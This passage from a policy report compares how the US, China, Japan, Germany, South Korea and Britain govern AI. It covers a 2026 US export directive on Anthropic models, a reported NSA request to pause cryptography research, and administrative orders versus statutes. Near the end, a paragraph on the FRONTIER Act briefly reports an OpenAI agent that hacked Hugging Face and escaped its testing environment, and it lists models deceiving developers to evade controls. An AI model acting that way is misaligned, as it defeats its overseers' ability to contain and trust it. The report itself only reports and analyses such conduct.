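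The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal who gets past the safeguards is as dangerous as a foreign one, but the directive barred only foreigners. It stopped Americans only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who had never relied on Fable 5's safeguards. As written, it even covered most of the staff of the UK institute, which had helped test those safeguards before launch.

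The risk could justify a pause of a few days while experts examined the report. It less clearly justified keeping known foreign researchers and defenders away from the models for two weeks.

### What the US center's tests had to do with it

In the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He said that assessing models was the job of another part of the Commerce Department, and named the US center. He also said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. A reader could easily conclude that the center had tested the bypass and that Lutnick had acted on the result.

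Kessler did not say exactly that, and the timing makes it doubtful. Amazon found the flaw after the release on Tuesday, and Lutnick sent the letter on Friday. The center could have checked a single report in that time, but no public record shows that it did. The four House members asked who had prepared the technical evaluations. We Got This Covered, an entertainment site repeating other reports, wrote that a White House official credited the NSA with verifying Amazon's findings, but this evidence is weak too.

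The center's role is clearer at the end of the episode. Anthropic says that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, their view of the old safeguards is in tension with a directive that assumed they were inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and the company does not say when they came to that view of the old safeguards.

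Anthropic had worked with US officials to test Fable 5 before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the officials had approved the launch. Three days after the launch, another part of the government restricted the model. Officials could therefore issue an order without a published finding from the center, and cooperating with the center's tests did not guarantee that a developer would avoid one.

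However, the center and the export bureau both answer to the commerce secretary, who can turn the center's findings into a licence requirement the same day. As in Germany, a written rule on what the testers may pass on would reassure developers, as would a promise to show a developer any finding used against it.

### A request to stop research

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners known to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked for the limit. OpenAI agreed but described it as a short-term step.

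The request reported in December went further because it concerned research, not a product. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier. Both companies had privately told the government of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

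Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement saying they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause and did not mention a request for one. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite refusal, although the companies could have paused some of the work without saying so.

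VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, attributes the request to the Trump administration and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He also writes that the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models", which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He names neither the models nor his sources, so the claim is more a reason to ask questions than an established fact. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI.

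| | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Reported cryptography request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What officials wanted** | No foreign access to two models without a licence | A first release limited to known partners | A pause, then work only by a small team |
| **Legal penalty for refusal** | Criminal and civil | None known | None known |
| **Company's response** | Disabled both models for everyone | Agreed for a short time | Restricted access to findings; announced no pause |
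| **How the public learned of it** | Anthropic's statement, then the leaked letter | OpenAI's announcement | Unnamed people talking to the press |

### Where a request ends and an order begins

A request becomes an order when refusing it would break a legal duty, regardless of its tone or whether the company eventually complies. By this definition, the telephone calls of 12 June were requests, even with a 90-minute deadline, because Anthropic could have ignored them without breaking any law. The letter at 5:21 was an order, and Anthropic's executives might have faced prosecution if the company had ignored it.

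Officials sometimes back a request with a threat. An official might tell a company that it is free to refuse, but that he will restrict its exports if it does. This is not an order, because the company has no legal duty to agree, but it is more than persuasion. American courts draw a similar line in speech cases. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies, but may not threaten them with government action in order to punish or suppress views the officials dislike.

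Kessler came close to making a general threat in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, used milder language in December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that he reminded the companies of their promise in the White House Accord to act responsibly. That pledge is unenforceable, so his reminder was only a request, though companies may feel more pressure to comply because he oversees the NSA.

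The government may sometimes make an informal request because it lacks the power to issue an order. Export law governs who receives a technology. The department could perhaps have used it to keep foreign employees away from the cryptography findings, but it probably could not have used it to stop American mathematicians from working on a problem in their own office. It can informally ask them to stop without identifying a legal power.

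Requests are also harder than orders for outsiders to check. Anthropic's customers could sue over the June directive, lawyers could compare the leaked text with the statute, and members of Congress could ask about particular sections. Outsiders can't do much of this when a request was made in a conversation that one side has not confirmed and the other disputes. Officials could make requests easier to check without publishing secrets by putting each one in writing, stating whether any legal power supports it, and sending a copy to the responsible committees in Congress.

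## Are governments turning to administrative orders?

Officials issued the June directive to Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed Order 14409, so it is tempting to conclude that governments have given up on AI legislation and now govern by order. Administrative orders, which take effect without a new vote of the legislature, include American executive orders, Chinese agencies' rules and letters to a single company. The claim that governments are turning to such orders has four premises:

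1. Orders on AI have multiplied since 2023.
2. The orders concern safety.
3. They stand in for statutes, meaning that they do work a legislature would otherwise have to do.
4. This is happening in many countries.

Orders that promote AI in schools, however numerous, are not evidence that governments are turning to administrative orders to regulate AI. Rules that fill in the details of a statute are not evidence either, because the legislature has already decided to regulate.

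### Twelve American orders

Presidents Biden and Trump have signed at least twelve executive orders mainly about AI since October 2023. Biden signed two, one on safety in 2023 and one on infrastructure in January 2025. Trump signed nine that are listed in the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, and a tenth in September 2025 on using AI in childhood cancer research. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* covers two earlier orders from Trump's first term.

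The number of orders has grown, but not steadily. There was one in 2023, none in 2024, nine in 2025 and two in the first nine months of 2026. Other counts differ because they include other kinds of document. For example, AI Ethics Lab's *U.S. Executive Actions on AI* (2026) lists eighteen "executive actions".

Only two of the twelve orders are about safety, Biden's Order 14110 and Trump's Order 14409. Seven mainly promote AI, for example by building data centers, supporting exports or funding research. Of the other three, one sets conditions on the models that agencies buy, one opposes state AI laws, and one replaces the term "artificial intelligence".

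Counting orders understates Order 14110, which contained 150 requirements by Stanford HAI's count, though most were tasks for agencies. Its requirement that developers report their tests was the closest any of the twelve orders came to replacing a statute on AI safety. The permanent version of that requirement never took effect, and Order 14409 is voluntary.

The June directive is better evidence of substitution. For 18 days the Commerce Department ran something like a licensing system for two models, although Congress had never passed a licensing law for AI. According to Bullock in Lawfare, officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months changed their tone after Mythos and even considered mandatory approval like the Food and Drug Administration's.

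Trump has also kept asking Congress for laws. In his order against state AI laws, he told his advisers to draft a federal bill, and even in the order on vocabulary, he gave his science adviser 60 days to propose changes to legislation.

### China's rules

China is the strongest example of a government turning to administrative orders. It has no national statute devoted to AI, as the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) noted in November. Instead, its agencies write binding rules for one technology or use at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach and explains that the rules are legally based on existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Agency rules rank below statutes and can't add duties without support from a statute or an act of the central government.

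The best-known example is the interim measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must assess its safety and file its algorithm with the regulator. Under a 2024 technical document, the company prepares by testing the model on banks of questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. According to a headline in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, China said 700 models had been filed.

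The penalties are less clear than the duties. The April 2023 draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* points out that the final version dropped these fines but left regulators free to impose penalties under other laws. Regulators can also order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service. Dropping a low cap may have made the rules harsher for large companies, although most commentators saw the final version as milder overall.

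The CAC and three other agencies issued the labeling rules in March 2025, which took effect that September. In many cases, companies must put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, sound and video. They must also embed hidden information about the source in the file. The penalties again come from other laws. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has sanctioned apps including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes stricter enforcement.

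On 10 April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued further rules on AI companions, services that imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The draft rules also required providers to watch for addiction and extreme emotions and to step in when they found them. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, lists the companion rules as one of three Chinese developments in July 2026, alongside new rules on AI ethics and AI agents.

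These rules mostly concern social safety, which covers forbidden content, deception, fraud and the protection of children, as well as shielding the Communist Party from criticism. They give much less attention to dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons. However, in September 2026 the CAC published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance.

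China is not newly turning to orders either, since its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on deepfakes in January 2023, before any of the institutes existed. If anything, it has started to move towards statutes. In 2025 its legislature was working on AI provisions for the Cybersecurity Law, which Singh reported would serve as a "guiding principle" for internet safety. The legislature passed a vague provision, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes as a general clause, in force since 1 January 2026, under which the state will improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring.

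After a press conference by China's planning agency on 3 November 2026, Caixin reported that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. In September the minister of state security had called for a full system of risk control, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) added that technology was outpacing existing laws. The new law probably won't come soon, because the central government planned in 2023 to send a draft AI law to the legislature and no such law has appeared.

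### Statutes in Japan, Germany and South Korea

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act took full effect that September. It directs companies to cooperate with government policy on AI, and lets the government investigate harmful cases and respond with guidance and advice. It contains no fines. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a basic plan under the Act, which sets policy for ministries and includes the commitment to double the staff of Japan's institute. A government headquarters also issued guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, which companies can ignore without legal penalty.

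The plan and guidelines are administrative acts, but they carry out a statute instead of replacing one. A statute also need not be stricter than an order. A Chinese company can lose its service for ignoring the filing rule, while a Japanese company that ignores the AI Promotion Act can expect only a letter of disapproval.

Germany's main instrument is the EU's AI Act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024. It binds companies in Germany directly, without a separate German vote. The rules take effect in stages:

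- The bans on certain uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025. Breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
- The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- Transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mills.
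- The rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A law of July 2026 called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

Germany still needs a national law to designate the supervisory authorities and set out how they impose fines. In February 2026, the federal cabinet approved a bill that would make the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor. The German government created its AI safety institute by administrative decision, but that decision imposed no new duties on companies.

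South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act, one of the first general AI statutes in the world, in December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling incidents. A presidential decree defines these models using a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same number Biden used.

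South Korea's science ministry can investigate and order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That maximum is twice the one under America's Defense Production Act, but neither would do much to deter an AI company. The legislature created the duty itself by statute, and the government used a decree for the part that needs frequent revision.

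### Britain has neither

Britain has neither a general AI statute nor a general order on AI. In a March 2023 policy paper, the government set out five principles, including safety and transparency, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The principles have no legal force, so a regulator can punish a company only under a law it already enforces, such as data protection law.

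British ministers have no equivalent of the Defense Production Act's broad power to require reports from AI developers, and they can't create one just by announcing it. They normally make binding rules through regulations under an act of Parliament. The October 2026 amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would work this way, with Parliament granting a power and ministers filling in the details later. If it passes, Britain may see more administrative orders on AI, but only because a new statute allows them.

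### State laws and unfinished federal bills

American states have legislated while Congress has not. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, little more than a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

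Congress has passed some statutes on AI, but hardly any on frontier models. The defence act for 2026, for example, requires intelligence agencies to track how safe, effective and fair their own AI models are. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes the act's provisions as "very limited guardrails". The act regulates the government's use of AI and places few requirements on developers.

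Several bills would go much further:

- **The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed it in 2025. As Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations and the fine as at least $1 million a day.
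- **The Great American AI Act.** This is a 269-page draft from June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish risk reports and hire licensed auditors, and the US center would get a statutory basis. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation.
- **The FRONTIER Act.** The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

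The June draft would also override some state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the clause focuses on laws that regulate how companies develop models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could displace three state laws on frontier developers. The industry dislikes the draft's audits, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

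The FRONTIER Act is directly relevant to the incidents of 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the act, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, and loss of control. Its author, who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had three days to report the agent that hacked Hugging Face.

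None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and reported that Trump still opposed regulation. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cited a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating their own safety bill. This was more promising than most bipartisan talks because Thune led the Senate's Republican majority.

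*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January after the November 2026 elections, and says this could bring a federal standard. Two days after the vote, the tech coalition Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress for AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

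Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the old Congress, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. It then needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, which Democrats can't reach without many Republicans. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto should push legislators towards light rules. Trump might accept a modest bill that also overrides state laws, since his administration has asked Congress for a national framework. He seems much less likely to accept a bill that requires testing before release.

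### Is it better to govern by order?

The first argument for orders is that they are fast. China's regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules were in force by mid-August, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect the same afternoon. South Korea's statute, by contrast, passed in December 2024, and no company will pay a fine under it before 2027.

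But legislatures can also act quickly. A California legislator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. That is roughly as long as China took to respond to ChatGPT, although California's legislators could build on an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. Speed is a good reason to use an order when a model is already on sale and may be dangerous, but a weaker one when officials have a year to prepare, as they usually do for rules on reporting or audits.

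Supporters also say that officials handle technical detail better than legislators. For example, Biden's order, South Korea's decree, California's statute and Hawley's bill all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which will eventually become outdated as training methods change. The South Korean government can revise its decree, and Biden's commerce secretary could have revised the number in the order, but changing California's statute requires a new vote.

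This is a good reason for a legislature to let officials set the number, but it doesn't justify doing without the legislature, since South Korea's arrangement has the same advantage and rests on a statute. Similarly, the European Commission can adjust the AI Act's compute threshold. People who defend orders on grounds of expertise are often making an argument for delegation, which is less controversial.

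Orders are also easier to correct than laws. Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, once the company had a better filter. The EU had to amend a law to delay its high-risk rules after deciding that companies and regulators were not ready. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the change came in July 2026, weeks before the first of these rules were due. Companies spent much of that time preparing for a deadline that might be moved.

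But a successor can undo an order just as easily. When Trump revoked Order 14110, a developer that had built a reporting system could discard it. California's law, on the other hand, took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed an order aimed at laws like it. An AI company planning a data center that will run for twenty years may even prefer a strict statute to a mild order that changes every four years, though few companies' lobbying reflects this preference.

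Secrecy is another common objection, and it applies to some orders much more than others. The US government publishes most executive orders, and Chinese agencies often publish drafts for comment. But the White House has kept the framework under Order 14409 secret, and the public learned of the June directive from Anthropic. Even less is publicly known about the NSA's reported request about cryptography research. Outsiders can argue about a bill's wording before it binds anyone, as they did with the FRONTIER Act.

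Even when an order is published, it can be hard to check whether agencies have carried it out. Stanford HAI's researchers could confirm only 11 of the 21 tasks under Order 14110 that were due within 90 days and that the White House had reported as complete. At 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69, leaving 20 that the public could not verify. A statute would not automatically solve this, because agencies can neglect statutes too. The same researchers had earlier found weak implementation of both orders and a statute from Trump's first term.

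The most serious objection is that orders lack democratic consent. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to MeriTalk, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump signed his order against those laws five months later. An elected president has his own mandate, but the vote was a very clear sign that senators opposed the moratorium.

Courts can correct an unlawful order, but they may act too late. Dan Barrett of the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut said in UConn Digital Journalism's *Trump uses executive orders to expand power* (2026) that judges may rule only "after effects have already taken place". The June directive is an example, since its controls ended before any court had ruled on them.

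One possible reply is that inaction is not very democratic either. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. If Congress fails to provide them, a president who acts alone may be closer to public opinion than Congress is. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban, and choosing between them is the legislature's job. The democratic objection to orders is also weaker in China, where voters do not choose the national legislature in competitive elections, so a statute adds less consent.

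Orders seem best suited to emergencies and to details that a statute has left open. They are a poor basis for lasting duties on companies. A legislature could keep most of the speed of orders and avoid most of their drawbacks by letting officials restrict a dangerous model for, say, 30 days, after which the restriction would lapse unless a court or the legislature approved it. The June episode would have fitted easily within that limit.

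### Where the claim holds

| | More orders since 2023? | About safety? | In place of a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Yes, mostly in 2025 | Two of twelve executive orders, and the June directive | Partly: Biden's reporting duty and the June directive |
| **China** | Yes, but the practice is older | Partly; mainly content and social harms | Largely, although the rules rest on older statutes |
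| **Japan** | A plan and guidelines | Partly | No, they carry out the 2025 Act |
| **United Kingdom** | No general order on AI | Not applicable | No; it relies on policy and existing laws |
| **Germany** | No comparable orders on companies | Not applicable | No, the EU AI Act applies |
| **South Korea** | A decree | Partly | No, it carries out the AI Basic Act |

The number of administrative orders on AI has clearly grown in the United States and China. A minority of the American orders concern safety, as does much of what China has issued if safety is defined broadly. Orders often take the place of statutes in China and occasionally do in the United States. The practice is not widespread, since Japan, South Korea and the EU have all passed general AI laws since 2023 and Britain has mostly used neither orders nor statutes.

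Six countries are a small sample, and a survey of fifty might find more that resemble China. But these six include the two countries that build most of the leading models, and even their governments are asking for legislation. The American trend toward orders could also strengthen without more support for them. If a Democratic Congress and a Republican president block each other's bills for the next two years, orders may be the only federal instrument left.
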